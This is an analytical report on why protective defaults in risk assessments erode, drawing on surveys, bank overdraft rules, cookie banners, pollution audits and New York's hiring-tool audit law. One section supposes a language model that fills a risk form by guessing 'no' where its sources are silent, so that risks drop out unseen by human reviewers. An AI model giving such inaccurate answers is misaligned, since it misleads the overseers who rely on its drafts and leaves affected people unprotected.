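In *Implementation of the forced answering option within online surveys*, Décieux, Mergener and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 625 German students to three versions of a questionnaire about relationships and sex. One group could skip questions, another had to answer everything, and a third had to answer but could choose "prefer not to answer". Of the students who tried to skip a question and couldn't, 35% quit, compared with 9% of the other students.

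The 35% figure exaggerates the effect of compulsion, because people who try to skip questions may be the ones most likely to quit anyway. Such people made up nearly everyone who quit in the compulsory group. Across the full groups, which random assignment had made similar, 14.1% quit when answers were compulsory and 13.7% when they were not. The groups differed more clearly in honesty. In the compulsory group, 24% of students admitted to some dishonest answers, compared with 21% of those who could skip and 13% of those who could choose "prefer not to answer".

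In a second experiment, with 914 students, forced answering did make people quit (Sischka, 2017, *The influence of Forced Answering on response behavior in Online Surveys*). Students who had to answer every question quit at a rate about 47% higher than those who could skip questions, though the true figure could be anywhere from 2% to 111%. Their answers to open questions were also shorter (54 characters on average, against 74) and more often meaningless (3.6% against 0.8%). This time there was no clear overall difference in admitted dishonesty.

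Employees can't easily abandon a form their job requires, so in risk assessment they are more likely to give short or empty answers. Making answers compulsory may also push them toward "no". *Higher response rates at the expense of validity* reports first results from another experiment, in which students who had to answer chose "no" more often on sensitive questions. On most risk forms, answering "no" leaves out an obligation. The students may have chosen "no" to protect their privacy, though, whereas an assessor would do so to save work or avoid an awkward conversation.

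A form can take a middle way between forcing people to answer and openly inviting them to skip. Décieux and colleagues describe a study by de Leeuw and others, who let people leave a question blank and then politely asked them again. This design produced more answers than the others in the study. A risk form could treat a second blank as an unsure answer and keep the obligation in place.

### How "not applicable" can beat "do not know"

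The AI Risk Map is a free, browser-based tool by one author, Akos Szonyi. It serves here as an illustration, since there are no published data on how people use it. *AI Risk Map User Guide* (Szonyi, 2026) describes 30 scope questions that determine which of 60 risks are relevant to a system. The assessor then answers up to 55 questions about evidence from the supplier and their own organisation. The same answers have different effects in the two parts.

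| Answer | Effect on a scope question | Credit on an evidence question |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The risk stays in | 1 |
| Partial | Not available | 0.5 |
| No | The risk drops out | 0 |
| Do not know | The risk stays in | 0 |
| Not applicable | The risk drops out | The question leaves the calculation |

A risk also stays in the assessment if the assessor leaves the scope question blank. Both parts of the tool therefore keep a risk in when there is doubt. An assessor who doesn't know whether a risk is relevant has to deal with it, and one who doesn't know whether the supplier has a safeguard gets no credit for it.

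The weak point is the "not applicable" answer. For each risk, the tool averages the credit from the relevant evidence questions and lowers the risk's likelihood by one level if the average is at least 0.85. Suppose ten equally weighted questions bear on a risk, and the assessor answers seven with "yes" and three with "do not know". The average is 7/10 = 0.70, so the likelihood does not change. If the assessor changes the three "do not know" answers to "not applicable", those questions no longer count, the average becomes 7/7 = 1.0, and the likelihood drops by one level.

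Changing two of the answers would be enough, because 7/8 is 0.875. The assessor could also pass honestly by getting the supplier to confirm two of the three safeguards, which gives 9/10 = 0.90. But that may take weeks and the supplier may say no, while relabelling the answers takes seconds.

Szonyi set the threshold high so that people couldn't game the assessment by answering "yes" to everything, and explains that a single "yes" is not enough. But under the guide's arithmetic, one "yes" and nine "not applicable" answers average 1.0. If the supplier never tested the tool on disabled applicants, marking that question "not applicable" is also easier to defend than a false "yes", because it sounds like a matter of opinion.

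Relabelling answers gains the team little at first. Under the default settings, a risk's likelihood and impact start at the same point on their scales, and lowering the likelihood by one level never changes the overall rating by itself. The lower likelihood matters once the team adds safeguards. For example, the tool gives a high rating to a risk that starts as "likely" with a "major" impact. If a safeguard lowers the likelihood by one level, to "possible", the rating is still high. But if relabelled answers have already taken off one level, the same safeguard lowers the likelihood to "unlikely" and the rating to medium. The guide recommends reporting high risks to senior management and reviewing them monthly, but reviewing medium risks only quarterly.

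Relabelling a scope answer has a larger effect, because a single "not applicable" can remove a risk altogether and may leave the assessor with fewer evidence questions to answer. Szonyi advises users to check the excluded risks before they finish, because a risk excluded by mistake won't appear on the final map.

### What doctors did with a similar rule

The same arithmetic applied to the income of British family doctors. A scheme that began in 2004 paid practices according to the share of eligible patients who received good care. Doctors could exclude patients for whom a target was unsuitable, such as people who were terminally ill or had ignored three invitations to attend.

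One target was to control blood pressure in patients with heart disease, and practices earned the full payment if they did so for 70% of these patients. A practice that had succeeded with 65 of its 100 patients could reach 70% by successfully treating five more, or by declaring eight of the others unsuitable, which would raise its score to 65/92, or 70.7%.

Gravelle, Sutton and Ma (2008), in *Doctor Behaviour under a Pay for Performance Contract*, studied 916 Scottish practices over the scheme's first two years. Only practices that had not yet reached the level for full payment could gain by excluding more patients, and in the second year they excluded more than the others did. From the difference, Gravelle and colleagues estimated that these practices had wrongly excluded about 0.9% of patients, or roughly one in nine of their exclusions. Another of their estimates was 1.3% of patients.

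Most doctors did not exploit the scheme as far as they could have. Practices could have treated 11.8% fewer patients without losing income. If assessors behave similarly, we should expect modest relabelling, mostly by teams below a threshold.

Requiring a reason for "not applicable" would help, but it might not be enough. The doctors had to choose from nine permitted grounds, and some exclusions still seem to have been financially motivated. A safer rule would give "not applicable" no credit until a second person had accepted the reason. That person could concentrate on forms where "not applicable" raises the score above the threshold.

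*The impact of primary care funding on health inequalities* (2025) reports that patients excluded from the count were slightly more likely to be older, poorer and ill with several conditions. Some will have been unsuitable for the targets. But in an AI risk self-assessment, answering "not applicable" could also exclude the disabled applicants whom a bias test most needs to cover.

### Warnings that people click away

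Friction is the time, effort and paperwork that a choice requires. Sunstein calls excessive friction "sludge" and is mainly concerned with burdens, such as long forms, that keep people from things they want or are entitled to. In risk assessment, friction can protect a safety obligation by making it slow to opt out, or undermine it by making it slow to comply. In the Australian trial, for example, no agency finished any of the longer assessments before the trial ended.

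Hospitals have a lot of experience with cautious software that is easy to overrule. When a doctor orders a drug that might interact with another or cause an allergic reaction, an alert interrupts the order. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert.

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) counted 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023, an average of 11 per patient with at least one alert. Clinicians overrode 98.9% of them, including 98.5% of those about life-threatening reactions. Their most common reasons were "Interaction noted, will take precautions" (43%) and "Chart Review: No Action" (29%). A later reviewer can learn very little about the patient from reasons this general.

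Overriding an alert is often the right decision. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) examined 496 overrides by the 62 primary care providers who overrode drug interaction alerts most often, and judged 68% of the overrides appropriate. The rest included overrides of alerts about drug combinations that could cause a sharp fall in blood pressure or damage the heart. If most alerts are false alarms, doctors learn to click past them and miss some of the real ones.

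Clinicians may override fewer alerts if the alerts are better targeted. In a large teaching hospital, prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe drug interactions, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. Some false alarms arose because the software looked for interactions over too long a period or ignored the patient's test results. A single combination of blood thinners caused half of the alerts, so improving one rule could have removed many of them. By contrast, clinicians overrode only 37% of 2,361 painkiller alerts based on each patient's genes, according to *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*. These alerts were much rarer and concerned different drugs, so we can't attribute the whole difference to better targeting.

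A second reader can catch some of the mistakes. At the teaching hospital, pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in 3.2% of cases, and prescribers accepted 79% of those recommendations. Reviewers of an AI form would have to read many harmless opt-outs to find each one that matters, and they could do this only if the form didn't raise an alarm at every slight doubt.

### Leaving a default without knowing why

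Sunstein has argued that a lack of information partly explains why defaults are powerful, but *Rethinking Nudge* (Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, 2020) argues that it can lead people to opt out. The paper distinguishes the effort of opting out, such as filling in a form, from the effort of learning enough to make a good choice. People tend to stay with the default when opting out takes a lot of effort, but if the difficulty is in learning about the options, they stay ignorant and may still opt out on a hunch. The paper calls such defaults "slippery".

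Their main example is pension saving, where employees can opt out by ticking a box but need a forecast of their lifetime income and needs to decide well. They report that about 60% of employees opted out of a default of saving nothing, and a similar share opted out of a default of saving 3% of pay, mostly without the knowledge they needed. The second share is higher than in Madrian and Shea's study, where most employees stayed at 3% in the short term. Someone who opts out only because they sense that 3% is too little may still be right.

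Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar also cite a study in Afghanistan in which employees opted out more often after a financial consultation, so people can also keep a default because they are uninformed. The effect of ignorance probably depends on what people already believe. An assessor with no view may keep the default, but a team that has spent months preparing a launch is likely to believe that the bias test is unnecessary.

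The private employer in the earlier cost example bears only a fifth of the harm, so if it can opt out with one click, its cheapest choice is to drop the bias test without investigating.

Extra paperwork is a clumsy remedy. Let m be the cost of the paperwork for opting out. An employer that leaves uninformed always pays m. One that investigates pays it only when the obligation turns out not to apply, which happens 70% of the time. The three choices now cost:

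- £12,000 + m to leave uninformed
- £14,000 + 0.7m to investigate, and opt out if the obligation does not apply
- £20,000 to include the test

Investigating is cheapest only if m is between about £6,700 and £8,600. With less paperwork, the employer still leaves uninformed, and with more, it buys the test without checking whether it needs it. A regulator is unlikely to set m within such a narrow range for one employer, let alone for thousands.

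Two other changes work better. One is for the approving officer to accept an opt-out only with evidence from an investigation, so that the employer can't opt out on a hunch. The other is to make investigating cheaper. If a standard test report from the supplier cut the cost of investigating from £8,000 to £5,000, the employer's total would fall to £11,000, and it would investigate even if opting out took one click.

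Whether extra work protects an inclusion default therefore depends on which step it makes harder. The effects in this table are inferred from the surveys, the medical evidence and the calculations above, not measured on AI risk forms.

| Step that takes more work | Likely effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Opting out | More people keep the obligation, including some who don't need it | French law requires a form and proof of identity from people who refuse organ donation |
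| Meeting the obligation | More people look for a way out | The council has to pay for a bias test and delay the tool |
| Admitting doubt | More people guess or choose "not applicable" | "Don't know" opens another page of questions |
| Finding out | More people act on what they already believe | The supplier won't release its test report |

A form should therefore make it easy to admit doubt and get information, and ask for evidence when someone wants to opt out. Long forms often do the reverse, because ticking "don't know" leads to more questions and ticking "no" leads to none.

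### When a language model fills in the form

A language model can draft a whole risk assessment before the assessor has read any of the questions. Models often guess when they lack a fact, although some do so far more than others. If a model replaces every blank and "don't know" with plausible text, an inclusion default for those answers has no effect.

Suppose a model drafts the scope answers for the AI Risk Map from a supplier's documents, and six of the 30 questions can't be answered from them. If the model enters "do not know" for all six, the risks tied to those questions stay in the assessment. If it guesses "no" for three of them, about six risks could drop out without anyone having decided that they were irrelevant, because each scope question covers two risks on average. Guessing "yes" would be safer, but it could add unnecessary work.

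The British government already uses a language model to draft risk assessments, though for fraud rather than AI. The Public Sector Fraud Authority's *Fraud Risk Assessment Accelerator*, updated in May 2026, describes a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-5.2. An official uploads documents about a government scheme. The software searches them, along with guidance by fraud experts, and passes the eight most relevant passages from each search to the model. The model lists possible frauds, then expands on each one. The official receives a spreadsheet showing who might commit each fraud, how, and with what result.

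The tool has 143 users and can produce up to 1,000 drafts a year. A qualified fraud risk assessor must review every draft, and the Public Sector Fraud Authority relies on this review to catch invented content. Experts have rated the quality of the drafts, but the authority has not published an error rate.

Human review is better suited to removing implausible risks, such as an unlikely fraud, than to finding missing ones, because nothing in the draft alerts the expert to a risk that the model left out. If the passages that the software selected lack an important fact, the model may still write a fluent draft, and the reader can't see that anything is missing. The reviewer might notice the gap by listing the main risks before opening the draft, but this takes up some of the time that the tool was supposed to save.

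An organisation could also require the model to quote the source documents for every answer that removes a risk or earns credit for a safeguard, and to answer "do not know" when it can't. The inclusion default would then apply where the documents have gaps. A reviewer would still have to check that each quotation is real and supports the answer, since a supplier's sentence about "rigorous testing" doesn't establish that anyone tested the tool on disabled applicants.

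## Do protective defaults survive when a business loses money by them?

Hardly anyone has a reason to talk employees out of staying in a pension plan, but keeping a bias test on a recruitment tool costs the employer money. The best-documented default that cost businesses money is an American rule on bank overdrafts, and researchers disagree about how well it worked.

### The American overdraft rule

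Until 2010, when a customer spent more with a debit card than their account held, US banks could let the purchase go through and charge an overdraft fee without asking the customer first. The average fee was $27, and the typical debit card overdraft was $20. In *When Nudges Fail*, the legal scholar Lauren Willis (2013) calculates that a customer who repaid the $20 after a week had in effect borrowed at an annual rate of over 7,000%. At banks that a federal regulator studied, the 14% of customers who overdrew their accounts five or more times in 2006 paid over 90% of the fees.

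The Federal Reserve changed the default for overdraft fees in 2010. From 1 July for new accounts and 15 August for existing ones, a bank could charge for overdrafts at cash machines and on one-off debit card purchases only if the customer had opted in. If the customer did nothing, the bank would normally decline the purchase and charge no fee. The rule did not cover cheques or regular payments. The regulators cited research on pension enrolment and expected most people to keep the new default.

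They also expected banks to resist. Customers could opt in only by an active step, such as ticking a box, after reading a standard notice that contained nothing else. Banks had to offer customers the same account terms whether or not they opted in.

### How banks made staying harder than leaving

Banks made it very easy to opt in to overdraft cover. Willis describes stamped, addressed cards with a box to tick, and cash machines that let customers agree by pressing a button. Some banks posted employees beside the machines to recommend the cover, or called customers who often overdrew.

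Keeping the default could be more bothersome than opting in, which a customer had to do only once. Some customers couldn't reach their accounts online until they had accepted or refused overdraft cover. Refusing did not stop the letters, emails and questions from cashiers, so a customer might have to refuse many times. In one survey, almost half of the people who had opted in said they did so at least partly to stop the marketing.

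New customers often had to tick "yes" or "no" when they opened an account. The regulators permitted this, although it meant these customers could not keep the default by doing nothing.

Because banks could ask for consent before the rule took effect, they also presented opting in as a way to keep an account unchanged. "People are scared of change so they'll opt in," one bank employee explained. Many customers misunderstood what they were agreeing to. Nearly two-thirds of those who opted in said they did so partly to avoid bouncing cheques, although the rule did not affect cheques. Sixty percent wanted to avoid a fee for declined debit card purchases, but there was no such fee.

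Much of this evidence comes from press reports, complaints on consumer websites and surveys by consumer advocates. It shows that some banks used these tactics, but not how common each one was.

### Who opted in?

Whether a protective default survives when a bank loses money by it depends heavily on the bank and the customer. Willis collected the figures for 2010 and for community banks, and PaymentsJournal's *CFPB Releases Overdraft Study* (2013) gives the averages for 2011. Most of these figures come from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that protects bank customers.

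| Accounts | Share that opted in |
|---|---|
| All accounts at a group of large banks, end of 2010 | 15% |
| Customers of those banks with 4 to 10 overdrafts in the first half of 2010 | 35% |
| Customers with more than 10 overdrafts in the first half of 2010 | 45% |
| The same heavy users, at the banks with the highest rates | 66% |
| Existing accounts, 2011 average | 16.5% |
| New accounts, 2011 average | 22.3% |
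| All accounts at community banks that offered overdraft cover, as the banks reported | 60% |

At the large banks, 85% of accounts kept the default, close to the 86% of employees who were saving under automatic enrolment in Madrian and Shea's study. But about three-quarters of bank customers never overdraw, so the default makes no difference to them. Most people can therefore keep a default even if many of those it was meant to protect give it up.

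Opt-in rates also varied widely between banks under the same rule. In 2011, more than 40% of new customers opted in at some banks and fewer than 10% at others, according to National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Releases Alarming Overdraft Fees Report*. The banks presented the choice differently, though their customers may also have differed.

A later CFPB study found that 30.5% of frequent overdrafters had opted in to overdraft coverage, 2.5 times the rate among other customers. ABA Banking Journal (2017) reports that the American Bankers Association took this as a sign that frequent users understood and wanted the service. Some surely did, since frequent overdrafters tend to have low credit scores and few other ways to borrow.

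Surveys that Willis cites make it hard to believe that everyone who opted in to overdraft coverage wanted it. In 2012, over 75% of people who had overdrawn in the past year said they would rather have a purchase declined than pay a $35 fee. Over half of those who had paid an overdraft fee on a cash withdrawal or debit card purchase did not believe they had ever opted in.

Willis concludes that the default "dramatically failed" to help frequent overdrafters. This conclusion seems too strong for the large banks, where more than half of even the heaviest overdrafters had not opted in by the end of 2010. It is much more accurate for the banks that pushed hardest for customers to opt in.

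### Did customers gain anyway?

The CFPB found that among previously heavy overdrafters who kept the default by not opting in, fees fell by more than $450 on average in the second half of 2010. Part of that drop might have happened without the rule, because people who overdraw unusually often in one period tend to do so less in the next.

Low, Nagypál and colleagues (2017), in *Data Point*, made a better comparison, between frequent overdrafters who had opted in and those who had not, over the same 12 months. They used about 240,000 accounts at several large banks. The two groups were alike in many respects. The typical customer who had not opted in had only four fewer overdrafts a year but paid 13 fewer fees. Customers chose whether to opt in, so opting in may not explain the whole difference.

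Natasha Sarin, a professor of law and finance, gives the most favourable verdict in *Making Consumer Finance Work* (2019). Using weekly data on account fees from 58,000 bank branches and quarterly reports from 4,800 bank holding companies, she concludes that overdraft reform made consumers better off, contrary to what prominent legal scholars had argued. But she also concludes that a cap on the fees shops pay for debit card purchases harmed consumers, because banks raised account charges to recover the money.

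Banks had predicted that overdraft reform would backfire too. One executive told the Federal Reserve that his bank would have to close 10 to 15% of its consumer accounts. Sarin advises regulators to pay more attention to what banks do than to such warnings.

Sarin and Willis can both be right, because they measure success differently. Willis judges the rule by whether the people who would gain most from the default stayed in it, while Sarin looks at whether consumers came out ahead. One industry estimate put overdraft revenue at $31.6 billion in 2011, less than 15% below its level before the rule. That is a modest percentage fall, but even a 10% fall would have saved customers about $3.5 billion a year. Sarin's verdict also covers several changes to overdraft rules, so it does not isolate the effect of the default.

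### Willis's four conditions

By comparing overdrafts with pensions, Willis arrives at four conditions under which a protective default is likely to fail:

- A business opposes the default strongly enough to spend money on getting people out of it.
- The business can reach people when they are able to leave.
- People find the decision confusing.
- They are unsure what they want.

Credit cards illustrate the first condition. Another US law requires card companies to get a customer's consent before they charge for going over a credit limit. This resembles the overdraft rule, but the law also effectively capped the fees at $35 a month. Most card companies made little effort to get consent because they decided the remaining income wasn't worth a campaign. Reducing what a firm gains from an opt-out can therefore protect a default better than adding rules about the opt-out form. For AI, a regulator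 could do this by making the obligation cheaper to meet or by fining firms that don't meet it.

A business can sometimes reach people even if it has no part in the opt-out process. When Sweden introduced individual pension accounts, the government ran the scheme and provided a cheap default fund. It also encouraged people to choose their own funds, and private funds advertised heavily. The most expensive funds were very successful at attracting people away from the default.

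The last two conditions are less straightforward, because confusion and uncertainty also make people keep a default. Someone who doesn't understand the options may treat the default as advice, or may trust a salesperson instead. Willis suggests that bank employees, who understand overdrafts, probably have overdraft cover only if they want it, whatever the default or the advertising.

Sunstein (2017), in *Nudges that fail*, gives two main reasons why defaults fail. One is that people who oppose a default persuade others to leave it, which matches Willis's account. The other is that people already strongly prefer something else. Both can lead people to leave a default, although the second seems to contradict her fourth condition. A customer with no clear view may leave because a bank makes a good pitch, while a team determined to launch its product would leave without being persuaded.

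### British banks and overdraft alerts

The default for British overdraft alerts held even though banks lost money by it. UK banks earned £2.3 billion from overdrafts in 2016, and a text message that warns customers in time to avoid a charge reduces that income. By early 2015, only 3 to 8% of customers had signed up for any kind of alert.

In *Time to act*, Adams, Grubb and colleagues (2018) worked with Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and two large banks to test automatic enrolment in alerts. The trials involved more than a million customers and ran from November 2017 to April 2018. At least 90% of customers in every group stayed enrolled. At one bank, customers could leave by replying "NO" to a text message, and between 6.9% and 9.8% left, depending on the alert. At the other, they had to change their settings, and between 0.5% and 1.7% left.

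Comparing that figure with the earlier 3 to 8% slightly exaggerates the contrast, because the trials excluded people who had already signed up. A trial at the first bank allows a fairer comparison. The bank enrolled some randomly chosen customers in a low-balance alert, and 90.5% of them stayed enrolled. It emailed others an invitation to sign up, and 9.1% did. Among customers who were neither enrolled nor invited, 0.4% signed up.

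But that alert made no measurable difference to what customers paid, so a default can hold without protecting anyone. Grubb, Kelly and colleagues (2024) found in *Sending out an SMS* that other alerts, which arrived just in time for customers to act, cut charges for unpaid items and for overdrafts without prior agreement by 17 to 19%, and charges for agreed overdrafts by 4 to 8%.

The British banks had reasons not to resist this default. They ran the trials with their regulator and gave it data on each customer's account. Automatic enrolment in two of the alerts was due to become compulsory in February 2018. The alerts that warned customers when they were using an overdraft saved the average customer only 28p to 46p a month. Customers also had little reason to opt out, since an unwanted text message is easy to ignore. A firm facing a £20,000 bias test has much more to gain by opting out.

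Even so, customers who opted out of the alerts tended to be those who had paid more in overdraft charges. In the trial for people with agreed overdrafts, those who opted out at the first bank had paid £8.83 a month, compared with £5.40 for those who stayed. At the second bank the figures were £14.88 and £7.75. This resembles the American pattern, but it doesn't prove that opting out was a mistake. Most of those who gave a reason said the alerts were not useful to them, and many already checked their accounts online or by phone.

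### Cookie banners and Apple's tracking prompt

Online tracking shows why it matters who writes the question. Websites and advertisers earn money by following people's activity, and Willis predicted in 2013 that they would undermine any default against it. Microsoft had already announced that its browser would, by default, ask websites not to track users, and tracking companies had said they would ignore the request.

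European law requires websites to get consent before they use most tracking cookies, the small files that let companies recognise a visitor. The default is no tracking, but each website designs the banner that asks visitors to accept it. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues tested common banner designs on 40 people. Removing the "reject" button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Showing more detailed choices on that screen lowered it by 8 to 20 points. Of the banners they examined from five popular suppliers on leading British websites, only 11.8% met the minimum requirements they drew from the law.

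The experiment was small, but a much larger one also found that banner design affects consent. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) varied the banner on a German website with more than 80,000 visitors. They estimated that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would agree to tracking by outside companies if banners left every box unticked and asked about each purpose separately.

Since April 2021, Apple has required any iPhone app that wants to track someone across other companies' apps and websites to ask permission through Apple's own prompt. Apple wrote the question and the two answers, "Ask App Not to Track" and "Allow", and lets developers, who want users to agree, add only a short explanation. Without permission, the app cannot get the phone's advertising identifier. A year later, the analytics company Flurry estimated that about a quarter of users worldwide allowed tracking.

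New customers at American banks and iPhone users both had to choose, so neither group could keep the default by doing nothing. The banks influenced how their customers saw the choice, whereas app developers had only one sentence to persuade users. Unlike Microsoft, Apple could also enforce a user's refusal, because it controls both the phone and the app store.

Enforcement was still incomplete. In *Goodbye Tracking?*, Kollnig and colleagues (2022) found apps that worked around the missing identifier by recognising a phone from its other characteristics. Apple also has a conflict of interest, since it sells advertising itself. In March 2025, France's competition authority fined it €150 million for how it introduced the prompt.

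### Who designs the opt-out, who profits and who checks?

| Case | Who designs the opt-out | Who profits when people leave the default | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| American overdraft fees | The bank, apart from a standard notice | The bank | Banking regulators |
| British overdraft alerts | The bank, in trials it agreed with the regulator | The bank | The FCA, with data on each customer's account |
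| Cookie banners | The website or its software supplier | The website and advertisers | Data protection authorities |
| Apple's tracking prompt | Apple | App developers and advertisers | Apple checks the apps, and competition authorities check Apple |
| AI risk self-assessment | Whoever writes the form, which may be the firm | The firm | An approving officer, and perhaps an authority later |

The defaults fared worst where a business that profited from the opt-out also designed it and nobody watched closely. The British banks also profited from the opt-out and designed it, but a regulator monitored the results. These are only four cases, and they also differ in how much money was at stake and how much people disliked the default. Still, they give regulators good reason to write the opt-out question themselves and to collect figures on how often each firm's assessors leave the default.

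### When the firm's own staff choose

A bank has to persuade its customers, but a firm assessing its own AI system can tell an employee what it wants. Willis's second condition is always met because the firm employs the person who chooses. Her third and fourth conditions matter less. An experienced compliance officer may understand the form and know what the launch team wants, whereas confusion might have made a less experienced assessor keep the default.

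In company law, experts have removed a default that threatened them. In almost every US state, shareholders can by default claim damages from directors who fail to take proper care. Directors draft changes to a company's articles and decide when shareholders vote on them. Willis reports that 99 of the 100 largest American companies had adopted a waiver of this liability. Shareholders may have had good reasons to agree, but the default clearly did not stop them from doing so.

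The people at risk also have less control over the decision. A bank customer who opted in by mistake would eventually see the fee on a statement and could cancel, but a job applicant never sees the council's form and can't restore a bias test that an assessor removed. For both reasons, an inclusion default may be weaker in a self-assessment than it was for overdrafts.

Other differences could make the default stronger in AI risk self-assessment. A bank customer who pressed a button at a cash machine did not have to give a reason, but an assessor who removes an obligation may have to write one down, sign it and get a colleague to approve it. If the tool later harms someone, an investigator can ask for that document. This only works if the rules require a record when the firm leaves the default, which the EU's AI Act does not always do.

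Employees do not always want what their employer wants. Willis cites bank staff who said they had to sell overdraft cover by deception, and a branch manager who resigned rather than do it. An assessor might similarly refuse to sign off on a weak reason, particularly if the assessor would be blamed for a missed obligation while the firm kept the savings. But at least one bank offered its staff a bonus for persuading customers who had used overdraft cover before to opt in, and a firm could also reward an assessor for getting a product launched on time.

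## What happens to risk findings when the assessed party pays for them?

An employee who assesses their own firm's AI system depends on that firm for a salary. An outside auditor whom the firm chooses and pays also has a reason to please it, despite seeming more independent. The best evidence of how this affects findings comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

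Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit an audit every year. An auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether these reports were true and whether a different system would make auditors more honest.

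Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported. The system had safeguards on paper. The regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports, and an audit firm could work for the same plant for only three years in a row.

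The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that qualified for these audits. For two years, a randomly chosen 233 of them had a reformed system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
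- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers repeated the checks at some plants under the usual system. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors had reported only 7% of these plants above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. The auditors reported 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% in the repeat checks. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant met the standard.

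The auditors also failed to identify some very clean plants. Their default answer had in effect become a figure just under the limit. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a narrow pass was cheaper than measuring properly.

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants that weren't paying them, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the drop.

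Pollution at the reformed plants fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that figure, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the fall came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. This pattern matches how the regulator punished plants. It mostly saved closure warnings and power cuts for plants far above the limit, so a plant slightly above it had little to fear from an honest report.

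The experiment shows that the four parts worked in combination, but not how much each contributed, because every reformed plant got all four. Two comparisons that were not randomised suggest that the accuracy bonus and the repeat checks helped. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped just as the bonus began, and auditors who had recently faced a repeat check at a plant under the usual system became more accurate at such plants. Higher pay alone would probably have done little, since an auditor could have kept the extra money and still invented the readings.

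Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water, though both figures depend on strong assumptions.

AI risk findings are harder to check by repeating the measurement. An engineer can measure a chimney's soot again, and an auditor could repeat the council's bias test, but nobody can measure whether "unlikely" was the right rating for a harm that hasn't happened yet. An employee also depends more on the assessed party than a Gujarat auditor with several clients did. The incentive to give a low rating could therefore be stronger in a self-assessment, and false findings would be harder to prove.

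The reform also did little about plants that avoided audits altogether, where more honest auditors could make no difference. In both years, about 30% of the plants in the reformed group submitted no audit, a share similar to that in the other group. These plants usually claimed that the requirement didn't apply to them.

### New York's hiring tools

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* raises this problem because employers hire the auditors who assess their automated hiring and promotion tools. Since July 2023, employers who use such a tool have had to get an independent audit for race and gender bias every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor must have no financial stake in the outcome. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

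The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or "substantially assists" it. Under city rules, a tool meets this test if the employer relies solely on its score, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers using identical software can therefore reach different answers about whether the law covers it. If the county council were in New York, it could argue that the recruiter's Friday skim of the reject pile carried more weight than the score.

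Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, found that suppliers of hiring tools had lobbied for narrower definitions in New York City's bias audit law. Civil society groups wanted the city to drop the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry groups wanted to keep it, and the city did. Employers who decide that the law doesn't cover them publish nothing, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision. In practice, uncertain cases are excluded by default, and the decision is made by the employer who would have to pay for the audit.

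For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students acted as job seekers four months after the law took effect and looked for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students and researchers found 18 audits (5%) and 13 notices (3%). Of these, 14 audits and 12 notices came from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York.

A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer ignored the law. The employer might not use such a tool, or might use one that the law doesn't cover. It might still be looking for an auditor, have put the audit on a page that nobody could find, or have broken the law by keeping a completed audit secret. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 373 employers without a published audit, anywhere from none to hundreds could have broken the law.

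Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Some were probably right. One company said it used these tools elsewhere but, to comply with the law, not for New York jobs. A published audit doesn't prove that the law applies, since one employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool wasn't covered.

The audits that employers did publish looked surprisingly good. American regulators often use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio is 0.75, and a ratio below 0.8 may prompt an investigation. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. But auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail this test. Some auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined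 to publish it.

An employer with a bad result has a reason to keep it secret. Local Law 144 doesn't ban biased tools, but a published audit could help someone sue for discrimination under other laws. A single continuing violation, at $1,500 a day, would cost at most $547,500 a year, but a discrimination case could cost much more. Wright and colleagues found one employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8. They don't know why, and the employer may have stopped using the tool.

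### What the auditors saw

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. The first hurdle for many auditors was a client asking whether an audit was a good use of resources. One auditor said it would be easy to choose rows of a client's data that gave "stellar results", but said they would never do it. The same auditor said clients who got bad results went through something like the stages of grief, first claiming they must have sent the wrong data.

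Some clients filled gaps in their data with reassuring assumptions. Some had not collected applicants' ethnicity or gender because the information was sensitive, and concluded that their tools couldn't be biased. Another had no data on gender and assumed that half of its applicants were women because about half of the American population is.

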